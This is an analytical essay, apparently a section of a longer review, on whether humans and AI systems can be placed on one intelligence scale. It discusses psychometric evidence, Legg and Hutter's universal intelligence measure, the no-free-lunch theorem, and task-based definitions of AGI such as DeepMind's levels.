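The tasks that people find hard only partly match the ones that models find hard. *RIDE* (2025) found that models tended to do worse on competition mathematics problems that people rated harder, with a correlation of −0.52, but many problems didn't follow the trend. *HUME* (2025) compared average scores on 19 combinations of task and language, and found a correlation of 0.52 between people's results and models'. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) looked at school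 and language tests. On the reading questions with the best match, the correlation between how easy people found a question and how likely a model was to answer correctly ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. On some other questions, models were more confident of the right answer when the question was harder for people.

The same total can therefore come from very different performances. Two test-takers who each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly may have as few as 20 correct answers in common. A teacher who sees a pupil solve a hard problem can usually assume that the pupil could solve an easier one of the same kind, but that assumption is less safe with a machine. A difficulty scale calibrated on people may therefore put tasks in the wrong order for machines.

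Total scores also depend on the mix of questions. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge for language models, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. In a simple average across questions, law counts almost six times as much as chemistry, though nobody has argued that law is a better sign of general intelligence. Training a model further on legal questions could raise its total without making it more general.

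### A general factor among models

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) looked for Spearman's pattern in machines. They collected results for 3,862 models from a public website and removed close copies, which left 591. The 12 tests covered mathematics, general knowledge, reading and common sense. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, which is also more than in people.

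Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower abilities beneath the general one, following a standard theory of human intelligence, but that model didn't fit. They found only one, a blend of knowledge and reading. They noted that none of their tests was spatial, which may have made the general factor look stronger than it is. They left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning knowledge and skill that a model has learned from its training data.

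A general factor could also appear because newer models are better at everything. Among children aged five to fifteen, for example, reading ability and running speed would correlate because older children do better at both. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) checked for this with 19 models and five tests. The factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variance at first and 77 per cent after he removed the effect of release date, so progress over time explains only part of it.

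The "fall" in Krakauer's title is based on much less data. On four tests, the factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 per cent among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to train models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that reasoning may be separating from recall, but says that four models are too few to confirm it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covered 156 models and ten tests, still found a single factor that accounted for 75 per cent of the variance.

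Even if people and models each have a general factor, they don't necessarily belong on the same scale. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* explains that *g* is a feature of a population and doesn't measure how general any one member is. Suppose that everyone in a group of people scores the same in mathematics as in memory, such as 50 and 50 or 60 and 60, while every model scores 40 points higher in mathematics than in memory, such as 80 and 40 or 90 and 50. Within each group, a single number captures all the differences, so the general factor accounts for 100 per cent of the variance. But the model with 80 and 40 is ahead of the person with 60 and 60 in mathematics and behind in memory, and the two general factors don't help to rank them.

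Gignac and Eva Szodorai have proposed that the term AGI should refer to this pattern of correlations instead of a level of ability. People have general intelligence in this sense whether they score high or low, so a set of weak models could have it too.

### When a failure hides an ability

Macphail's point about animals has a counterpart for machines. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) distinguish performance, how well a system does on a task, from competence, its capacity to do well under ideal conditions. A nervous student may fail an exam despite knowing the subject. They argue that researchers readily make this allowance for people but seldom for language models.

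One example concerns sentences with nested clauses, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", where the verb "are" has to agree with the distant word "keys". Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled such sentences better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, which the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few worked examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had faced.

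Other cases are harder to settle. Some models matched people at completing patterns of letters, but did worse when researchers shuffled the order of the alphabet. The researchers took this to mean that the models couldn't reason by analogy in general. Defenders replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models of the time did badly unless they could run code.

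The reply is a good defence of the models' competence at analogy, and giving them the tool would test it. But if the claim is that a model is human-level at shuffled-alphabet problems without tools, the failure counts against it, whatever the cause. Anyone who claims human-level performance has to state the conditions, including tools, worked examples and time to think, because they are part of the task. Millière and Rathkopf cite studies in which the same model fails a problem when it has to answer quickly and solves it when it can compute for longer.

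They also criticise what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a machine lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people. In their view, what matters is how widely the machine's method works. A table of the sums of every pair of five-digit numbers would have 8.1 billion entries and give the right answer for each pair, but it would be useless for six-digit numbers. A general method of addition works for both, even if no person adds that way.

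A related mistake is to compare machines with an idealised human. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses this bias, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation". A critic may require near-perfect grammar from a model before granting that it knows the rules, yet dismiss people's mistakes as slips. Testing people under the same conditions as the model removes this double standard.

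Claims of hidden competence carry the same risk as Macphail's hypothesis, because a defender can always blame an untested obstacle. The same rule applies, and it is easier to follow with machines because researchers can give a model a tool, more time or a different prompt, then repeat the test on the same model with no memory of the first attempt. They can't do this with a goldfish.

### What a shared score licenses

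Suppose a person and a machine each answer 60 of 100 algebra questions correctly under the same conditions. If the questions were a random sample from a larger pool that neither had seen, the score predicts how each would do on the rest of the pool. With 100 questions, the usual margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. The prediction is equally good for both because it depends on how the questions were sampled, not on how the person and the machine find the answers.

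Predictions about anything outside the pool need more than the score. Employers trust exam results because they have long experience of what people who pass can do, and nobody has that experience with a new kind of machine. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had made up. Passing the bar exam is a fairly good sign that a person won't invent cases, but a less reliable one for a language model, which can pass and still invent them.

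Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should develop new tests for machines instead of borrowing human ones. This is good advice for measuring a machine's traits, but a claim that a machine performs a stated task at human level doesn't require the machine and humans to share a trait. A hospital that wants to know whether a program can read X-rays as well as its radiologists can give both the same X-rays and count the mistakes. It would need a second test to find out whether the program can also explain a diagnosis to a patient, a skill it might take for granted in a radiologist.

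P3 is therefore true but gives P4 little support. Schoolchildren also sit exams that someone else has set, and people still compare their marks. The problem is that a machine may achieve a score without having what usually goes with it in people. This matters little for a claim about one task but a great deal for a claim about intelligence in general, such as the 2026 claim in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence.

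## Definitions that leave humans out

Anyone who doubts that humans are a good standard for intelligence can try to define it without mentioning them. Humans could still be measured on the resulting scale, just as a horse can be weighed in kilograms even though the kilogram isn't defined by horses. Such a definition could supply the common scale that P1 requires and P4 rules out.

### Universal intelligence

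The best-known attempt to define intelligence without reference to humans is *Universal Intelligence*, by the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007). They collected experts' definitions of human intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

An agent here is anything that acts, and its environment is whatever it interacts with. On each turn, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, but a good player would notice if they were biased and change the guess.

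The formula adds up an agent's success in every environment, and gives simple environments more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in *E*

- π (pi) is the agent, described only by how it acts after each possible history.
- μ (mu) is an environment, described by how likely each observation and reward is after each possible history.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
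- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, a number between 0 and 1.

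Legg and Hutter couldn't weight all environments equally because there are infinitely many, so they based the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. They point out that intelligence tests already reward using this principle. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

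The calculation is easier to follow with three games instead of infinitely many. In the first game, one of two levers always pays. In the second, a lever pays only if the player did not pull it last time. The third is chess. The complexities and rewards in this table are made up:

| Game | Complexity | Weight | Chess computer | Simple learner | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lever pays | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
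| Alternating levers | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |

The person scores 0.9/4 + 0.9/8 + 0.3/1,024, or about 0.338. The simple learner, a program that repeats whatever action has brought the most reward so far, scores 0.25. The chess computer scores about 0.001. Legg and Hutter accept this kind of result, and say that Deep Blue would rank below a very basic learning program because it can do only one thing.

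The weights also mean that skill at complicated tasks adds almost nothing to the score. Becoming a perfect chess player would raise the person's total by less than 0.001. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the same objection to the full formula, because almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the ones below. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The razor is a rule for choosing between explanations of the same evidence, so it gives no obvious reason to weight simple environments such as lever games more heavily than complex ones such as hospitals.

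### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter measure complexity on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program, and there are infinitely many to choose from. They thought the choice would make little difference. Any of these machines can imitate any other using a translating program, so changing the machine changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits.

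But a few bits can matter a great deal, because each added bit of complexity halves the weight. Suppose a second reference machine has a built-in command for chess, so that chess has a complexity of 1 bit and the lever games have complexities of 11 and 12 bits. No complexity has changed by more than 9 bits, but 9 bits change a weight by a factor of 512. The chess computer plays no better than before, but it moves from last place to first with a score of 0.5, ahead of the person at about 0.151 and the simple learner at about 0.0005.

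Hutter himself helped to show how heavily the score depends on the choice of reference machine. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe an environment in which one first action brings full reward for ever and the other brings none. Some reference machines give this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight, so every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. They also prove that for any policy a program can carry out, including doing nothing, some reference machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can come close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

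A defender could rule out contrived machines. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but say that nobody has found a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how short a program they need to imitate one another, and found that the method gives no stable answer. Requiring a short translation to and from a standard machine would still leave the problem of choosing that standard.

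The choice of reference machine matters much less for prediction, because a forecaster who starts with odd assumptions makes a limited number of extra mistakes before learning from the evidence. The weights in an intelligence score are part of its definition, so evidence can't correct them. Choosing a reference machine for the score is therefore like deciding how much memory should count compared with mathematics.

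A short list of tests needs no weights if a machine counts as at least human-level when it matches the human score on every test. Leike and Hutter show that this fails for the set of all computable environments. If two agents would act differently at some point, one environment rewards the first agent's action at that point and punishes every other action, and another does the same for the second agent's action. A machine could therefore match a person in every computable environment only by always acting as that person would. The requirement makes sense only for a list of tasks that leaves out most environments, and someone has to choose which tasks to include.

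### A quantity nobody can compute

Even after choosing a reference machine, nobody can calculate the score, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. Any program that outputs an environment's description proves that *K* is at most that program's length. Proving that no shorter program exists would require running all the shorter ones, some of which may never stop. Because of the halting problem, there is no general way to tell which ones those are.

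This doesn't make the definition meaningless. Legg and Hutter compare it with the definition of a random sequence as one without any pattern. Nobody can check for every possible pattern, but statisticians can check for many and reject sequences that contain one. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness proposed a way to estimate the score. José Hernández-Orallo had already built a related test, the C-Test, which replaces *K* with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time. It asks people or machines to continue series of letters such as "a, d, g, j", where the answer is "m". According to Legg and Hutter, people who took it got plausible results, so a test based on formal complexity can put people and programs on one scale. But the C-Test only asks test-takers to continue or complete patterns, and it assumes they know the alphabet.

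### Does an organism fit the formula?

In the definition of universal intelligence, reward comes from the environment. This is natural for a game but odd for an organism, because sugar is a reward only if the organism can live on it.

Legg and Hutter concede the point. They write that reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the state of the world, and that humans make this interpretation internally, as when touching something hot causes pain. But they couldn't let the agent set its own rewards, because a perfect agent would then always give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. In their view, a more accurate model would have a third part, a goal system that inspects the environment and rewards the agent. For simplicity, they make the goal system part of the environment.

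For an animal with a brain, the goal system could be the rest of the body. The brain would be the agent, and hunger would be a signal from outside it. This division fits Barrett's account of the brain as the manager of the body's budget, but it fits a bacterium less well, since a bacterium's sensing is only partly separate from its metabolism.

The formula also gives an agent that dies the same score as one that lives on but receives no further reward. In Leike and Hutter's version, an environment can stop sending signals altogether. They mention that someone could interpret this as the agent's death, but the mathematics doesn't depend on that interpretation. AIXI also can't represent itself as part of the world it acts on. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, but add that recent work extends the theory to agents that can.

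So a defender of the strong reading of P2 can fairly object that the formula leaves out why anything matters to an organism. But people can still play the coin game, and their winnings are as definite as a program's. In practice, though, a person who doesn't want the coins will play badly, which is Macphail's problem with hungry and well-fed fish. Legg and Hutter also warn that teaching by reward mixes up the ability to solve a task with the ability to find out what the task is.

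Measuring success biologically, by survival or number of offspring, would not be an improvement. Legg and Hutter remark that bacteria might then be the most intelligent life on Earth.

### No free lunch

Some critics argue that no agent could be generally intelligent. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, all methods of solving problems do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally.

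For example, three days that can each be sunny or rainy make eight possible weather sequences. One forecaster always predicts that tomorrow will be like today, and another always predicts the opposite. Each forecasts the second and third days of every sequence, which makes 16 forecasts in all. The first forecaster is always right when the weather never changes, and the second is always right when it changes every day. Over all eight sequences, each is right eight times.

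The tie depends on giving the eight sequences equal weight. In a place where sunny days usually follow sunny days, the first forecaster does better. The theorem therefore shows that every successful learner relies on some assumption about its world. It doesn't show that the assumption must be narrow, or that no learner does better than others in our world. Chollet, an AI researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, points out that the tasks that matter in our universe are nothing like an equal mixture of all possible problems. Yampolskiy also cites work by the physicist Max Tegmark and others, who think neural networks do well partly because physical processes have simple regularities, such as nearby things affecting one another more than distant ones. Legg and Hutter similarly reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because it doesn't weight environments equally.

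Yampolskiy argues instead that an AI could avoid the theorem by containing many algorithms and choosing between them. This doesn't work, because a rule for choosing between algorithms is itself an algorithm, and would do no better than any other when averaged equally over all problems.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use the theorem to argue against definitions of AGI that cover everything computable. They also argue that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat it. But a general learner can wait to see which tasks it faces instead of preparing for all of them in advance. What it learns for one task also often helps with others, as arithmetic helps with both accounting and physics.

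They also reject universal intelligence as "not feasible", because no finite system could do well in all computable environments. That would be a good objection if the target required a perfect score, but universal intelligence is a scale, which can be useful even if no system reaches the top.

### Undefined or only relative?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar argues that "this system is an AGI" has no meaning until someone specifies four things: a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as computing power, time and the use of tools. He then defines AGI by nine conditions, none of which refers to people. The first, breadth, requires the system to reach a set score on all but a small share of the tasks it is likely to meet. Others require it to learn new tasks within the budget, benefit from earlier tasks, cope with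 small changes and accurately estimate its chance of success.

He then proves that the same system can be an AGI for one mixture of tasks and not for another. The proof is correct but shows very little. It compares a mixture containing only one task, which the system does well, with a mixture containing only another task, which it does badly. Nobody would call the first mixture a test of general intelligence.

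A second result, from Majumdar, is that changing the mixture of tasks can stop a system from counting as an AGI. He says that "arbitrarily small" changes can do this, but his proof requires a change larger than the share of failures that the definition allows. If the definition allows a system to fail on 5 per cent of tasks, and it currently fails on 1 per cent, slightly more than 4 per cent of the mixture would have to change to tasks that it fails. A tiny change would be enough only if the system were already close to the limit, which is true of any pass mark.

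A third result is that, for a finite list of tasks, a system's lowest average score over all possible mixtures of those tasks equals its score on its worst task. Majumdar concludes that no claim of AGI can be independent of the mixture. But the result also shows that a claim can be independent of the mixture if it requires a minimum score on every task, as "at least human-level" does.

Majumdar also argues that no program could correctly determine, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, which is related to the halting problem and concerns what programs do when they may run for ever. But his own definition gives each system a limited budget, so with a finite list of tasks, a tester could run the system on each one until its budget ran out and then check the scores. His result is more plausible for an unlimited range of tasks, but testers already know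 that passing a sample of tasks doesn't prove success on all of them.

From these results he concludes that strong claims about AGI are "not false but undefined", and that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are category errors. A comparison with velocity suggests a milder conclusion, that these claims and forecasts may be meaningful once someone specifies what they are relative to. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train moving at 100 has a velocity of 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the track. Her velocity is undefined until someone chooses a reference frame, but velocity is still a meaningful concept, and people can still predict when the train will arrive.

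The comparison with velocity only partly holds for AGI. Speed usually means speed relative to the ground, but "general" has no such default. Velocities are also easy to convert, since adding the train's velocity to a passenger's velocity relative to the train gives the passenger's velocity relative to the ground. An average over one mixture of tasks can't be converted into an average over another without the separate scores. A capability profile provides those scores, so anyone can calculate the average for any mixture of tasks, as long as each task has been tested.

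AGI is therefore relative to a set of tasks, and a claim about it that leaves out the tasks is incomplete. Nilsson's forecast that machines will do most paid jobs is not a category error, since it specifies the tasks. This relativity doesn't support P4 either, because once someone has fixed the tasks, the measure of performance and the resources, both a person and a machine can have a score. The resources are the hardest part to make equal, because there is no obvious way to compare a person's years of schooling with a machine's training.

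### Are people general?

Majumdar adds that people would not count as general, since they have adapted to a narrow range of tasks. Yampolskiy had argued this in more detail, calling an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. Programs can predict people's age and whether they smoke from pictures of the retina, and recover passwords from the sound of typing. He thinks no unaided person could learn to do either, so people are not general by his definition.

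He also uses a thought experiment by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. In it, a surgeon cuts the million or so nerve fibres that run from each of an infant's eyes to the brain, then reconnects them in a random order that never changes. All the information still arrives, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain is wired for neighbouring fibres to carry neighbouring parts of the image. A neural network without this built-in assumption would learn equally well from scrambled and unscrambled pictures, though it would probably need more pictures than a network with it.

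These examples show that people can't learn everything. They show that people are not general only if "general" means "able to learn everything that anything can learn", and by that standard a single skill that only bats can learn would mean that no other animal and no machine is general. In an interview that Yampolskiy quotes, LeCun said that there is no such thing as general intelligence but that we can talk about rat-level, cat-level or human-level intelligence. He therefore assumed that there is a human level of intelligence, even though he denied that it is general.

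LeCun returned to the subject in the 2026 paper on specialisation, which he wrote with Goldfeder and two others. They argue that evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and that people then defined generality by their own abilities. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. Ordinary computer programs beat him easily, so the four conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards and that humans are bad at it.

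Goldfeder and colleagues report that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would do well in all computable environments, while a general one, as Musk and Hassabis use the term, could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. They think the human brain can do this. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither general nor universal. Even if the brain could in principle compute anything, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The group argues that people feel general because they can't see their own blind spots.

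Carlsen is a poor example here. His losses reflect his chess ability, not his generality, since he can also cook, drive and hold a conversation. If anything, the example counts against P4, because it puts a person and a machine on one scale, where the machine clearly wins.

The two senses of "general" also fail to separate people from machines. No finite system meets the first standard, because each can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Almost any computer meets the second, since even an ordinary laptop could run any program, including one that learns, if it had unlimited time and memory. A useful standard has to lie between these two and specify which tasks count and how much time and help is available.

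Goldfeder and his co-authors call human-based definitions of AGI inconsistent, because something limited to human abilities isn't truly general. They would rather aim for what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Their objection concerns the word "general" and doesn't address what "human-level" means.

### Putting people back on the scale

By 2026 Legg and Hutter were combining their measure with a human benchmark. Genewein and colleagues, including both of them, define AGI as a system that reaches the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. Universal AI is the theoretical agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. They use that score as a guide rather than a literal measure, and say that because it is continuous they don't need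 to specify exactly where AGI or ASI begins.

But the human mark may not be where they expect it on the universal scale. In 2007 Legg and Hutter suggested that people might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the brain specialises in handling information from human senses. Yampolskiy went further in 2020, saying that AI was already smarter than any person when averaged across all possible problems. Neither claim rests on measurements. If either is right, a program could pass the human score on the universal scale and still be far below the median human on most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues mention the option of restricting the measure to tasks of current and future human interest. That would bring the two marks closer together by letting people decide which environments count, so the definition would no longer leave humans out.

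They also note that the human level is "a moving target", because people with better technology and education can do more. At the extreme, people could match an ASI at any task by building one and using it. To prevent this, they compare ASI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would have to do reliably better than such a group, and perhaps ten times faster.

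This fixes a human standard much as Watt fixed the horsepower. Genewein and colleagues don't do the same for AGI, which they compare with the median person today. An employer would probably prefer a present-day comparison, since she wants to know how a program compares with the accountant she could hire now, who has a spreadsheet and perhaps an AI assistant. A program that outperforms the median accountant with a pencil might still do worse than the median accountant with a spreadsheet.

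## Definitions by the tasks people can do

Many definitions of AGI require a machine to match or beat people at a range of tasks. They assume P3, since someone other than the machine chooses the tasks. They differ on which tasks count and which people set the standard.

### Paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, approves of the definition's focus on results rather than inner workings, but objects that some tasks associated with intelligence have no clear economic value. Creativity can earn money through books and films, and emotional intelligence may help someone run a company, but nobody is paid for comforting a friend. The paper adds that a system creates economic value only when someone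 puts it to work. If the law barred machines from practising medicine, a machine could diagnose better than any doctor and its ability might still not count under this definition.

The charter also leaves open how to measure "most". Suppose that 60 people cook and clean for $10 an hour, 40 do office work for $30, and all work the same hours. A machine that outperforms people at all the office work and nothing else covers 40 per cent of the hours but two-thirds of the pay. If competition from machines then cut the price of office work to $2 an hour, that work would make up only 12 per cent of total pay. Measured by pay, the machine would count as an AGI at first but not later, even if its abilities stayed the same. Using the prices of a fixed year would prevent this.

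Contracts can depend on such details. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in October 2025 that an expert panel would check any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. If the panel relied on the charter's wording, it would have to decide whether to measure work by hours or by pay.

Surveys of AI researchers use a stricter definition. Katja Grace and her colleagues, who run some of the largest, define high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They ask respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people will adopt. Requiring "every" task avoids the problem of measuring "most", but the definition adds a condition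 about cost, so a machine that translated novels better than anyone at ten times a translator's fee would not count.

The same surveys also ask when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the combined forecasts gave an even chance of machines being able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. An occupation seems to be a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that respondents think of different activities when they read "task" and "occupation", and that the word "every" doesn't make clear which activities are included.

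### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions and replaced the single finishing line with levels:

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
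| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Level 0, below these, is for things that aren't AI, such as a calculator. A later version of *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* renames Level 4 "Exceptional".

A system also counts as narrow if it does a clearly limited set of tasks, or general if it does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A general system's level is the minimum performance it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, for example, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging on most other tasks, so they rated the models "Emerging AGI". They thought that "Competent AGI" came closest to what most earlier writers had meant by AGI, and that OpenAI's charter described something nearer Level 4.

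"Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question, so the comparison group changes from task to task. A system that translates Finnish as well as the median Finnish translator is better at it than nearly everyone. A Competent (Level 2) AGI would match the median chemist at chemistry and the median lawyer at law. This standard makes sense for an employer, who would hire a chemist to do chemistry, but it puts even Level 2 beyond any single person.

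In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) also propose a scale of generality, with five grades ending in a system that can do every human cognitive task in every domain. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they criticise Morris and colleagues for treating generality as all or nothing. Grades remove the sharp border between narrow and general, but the top grade still depends on someone being able to say what all the human cognitive tasks are.

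Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. For each faculty, a tester would find the percentage of people that a system outperforms. The comparison group would be a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school, working with the same instructions and tools as the system.

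This changes the comparison group. A system that knows more law than most adults could still know far less than any lawyer. Burnell and colleagues accept that their tests can't replace trials on the actual work, and that researchers still have to show how each faculty affects success at real tasks. They propose a method, and the profiles in their paper are hypothetical.

They describe a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties as able to match at least half the people in the sample. That is true of each faculty separately. But if the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 (½ to the power of ten) would be below the median on all ten, so a system just above the median on every faculty would outperform only that person on all of them. The same proportion would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real figures would be higher,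 but they would still be below half unless the same people were always in the top half. Few people are at least average at everything, so a machine that was would have fewer weaknesses than most of us.

### Can anyone write the list?

Morris and colleagues discuss five tests proposed by the psychologist Gary Marcus: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. A short list like this is easy to write, and failing some of the tests may show that a machine isn't an AGI, but passing all five doesn't show that it could do a sixth task.

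The cooking test also requires a body. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks, partly because robots lag behind other AI. Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot in their category of generation, although they also call their subject cognitive. The American computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that anyone can separate cognitive tasks from physical ones, and uses a dishwasher as her example. Loading one takes hands and a plan for fitting in awkward pans. To repair it, someone has to reason about why the water won't drain, and may need to reach inside to find a loose hose.

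A list can include tasks that mix thinking with physical action. Loading a dishwasher so that everything comes out clean and unbroken, for example, has a clear standard, and a person and a robot can both attempt it. Such tasks are a problem for definitions that count only the cognitive part. A tester could have the machine give instructions and a person carry them out, but the person would quietly correct bad instructions, just as people helped Clever Hans without meaning to.

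The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik holds that exploring, exploiting and caring are abilities that conflict. A cook who tries a new recipe every night will serve some bad dinners, but one who always makes the same dish won't discover a better one. A parent who spends the evening caring for a sick child has no time to do either. If abilities conflict in this way, nothing can be as good as possible at all of them at once, and a single total score doesn't show which abilities were favored at the expense of others.

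But to be "at least human-level", a machine has to match people, who face the same conflicts between abilities and have some of each. It doesn't need the best possible score on everything. Gopnik's point is a stronger objection to a standard that combines the best explorer, the best exploiter and the best carer, since no person is all three. The higher levels proposed by Morris and colleagues come close to such a standard, because they compare the machine with a different group of experts for each task.

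The philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu questions whether lists of tasks describe human life at all. In an essay for The Hinternet, he writes that "Human beings do not wish to perform intellectual tasks." They want, he says, to make a name for themselves, or to prove wrong a stepfather who said they would amount to nothing. He describes a boy, visibly nervous and joyful, who won a world competition for adding four-digit numbers at speed. A calculator would have got the same totals, but in Smith-Ruiu's view it would have done a task that people had already separated from the lives that gave them a reason to do it.

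He suspects that such definitions also favour some lives over others. When people read "any intellectual task that a human can do", they imagine an office worker using spreadsheets and forget the healer in Madagascar whose rituals are secret. He grants that defenders of AGI usually mean a machine that could learn any such task, including an unfamiliar Central Asian language like Karakalpak, but he says they should then include learning in the definition.

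A forecaster can accept most of this and still need only a list of tasks, because predicting job losses or danger doesn't require a theory of human life. Someone who wants to know whether machines will replace payroll clerks needs to know whether they can run a payroll, not why people become clerks. Similarly, a program that can break into a power station's computers is dangerous whether or not it has a human hacker's motives.

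But they don't need the same list, and perhaps neither needs one that covers everything people do. The program that attacks power stations would be just as dangerous if it couldn't write a sonnet. Smith-Ruiu's complaint about office workers also applies to forecasts. A list drawn from desk jobs would be little help in predicting when healers, nurses or plumbers might lose their work, and a claim based on it that machines can do "what people do" would be false for most people.

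### The argument that AI is already there

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that AI has already reached this level. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin works on machine learning, and Leon Bergen works on linguistics and computer science. They start from the common idea of "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", according to passages in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. They then describe general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities, and show what is sufficient with clear examples of what has general intelligence (people) and what doesn't (a pocket calculator).

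Their argument has five steps:

1. People have general intelligence, although no one can do everything and everyone makes mistakes.
2. We recognise it in other people from their behaviour, conversation and problem solving, without looking inside their heads.
3. The same kind of evidence should count equally for machines.
4. Current language models supply more of this evidence than we require of individual people.
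5. General intelligence best explains the evidence, so the models have it.

The last step is an inference to the best explanation. A doctor diagnoses measles because it explains a patient's symptoms better than anything else does, even though no single symptom proves it. General intelligence can likewise be inferred without a single test that proves it.

Erika Johnson, in an article for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest, named after Turing's test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold medals in academic olympiads, solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. The four thought that leading models had already reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would exclude nearly all humans.

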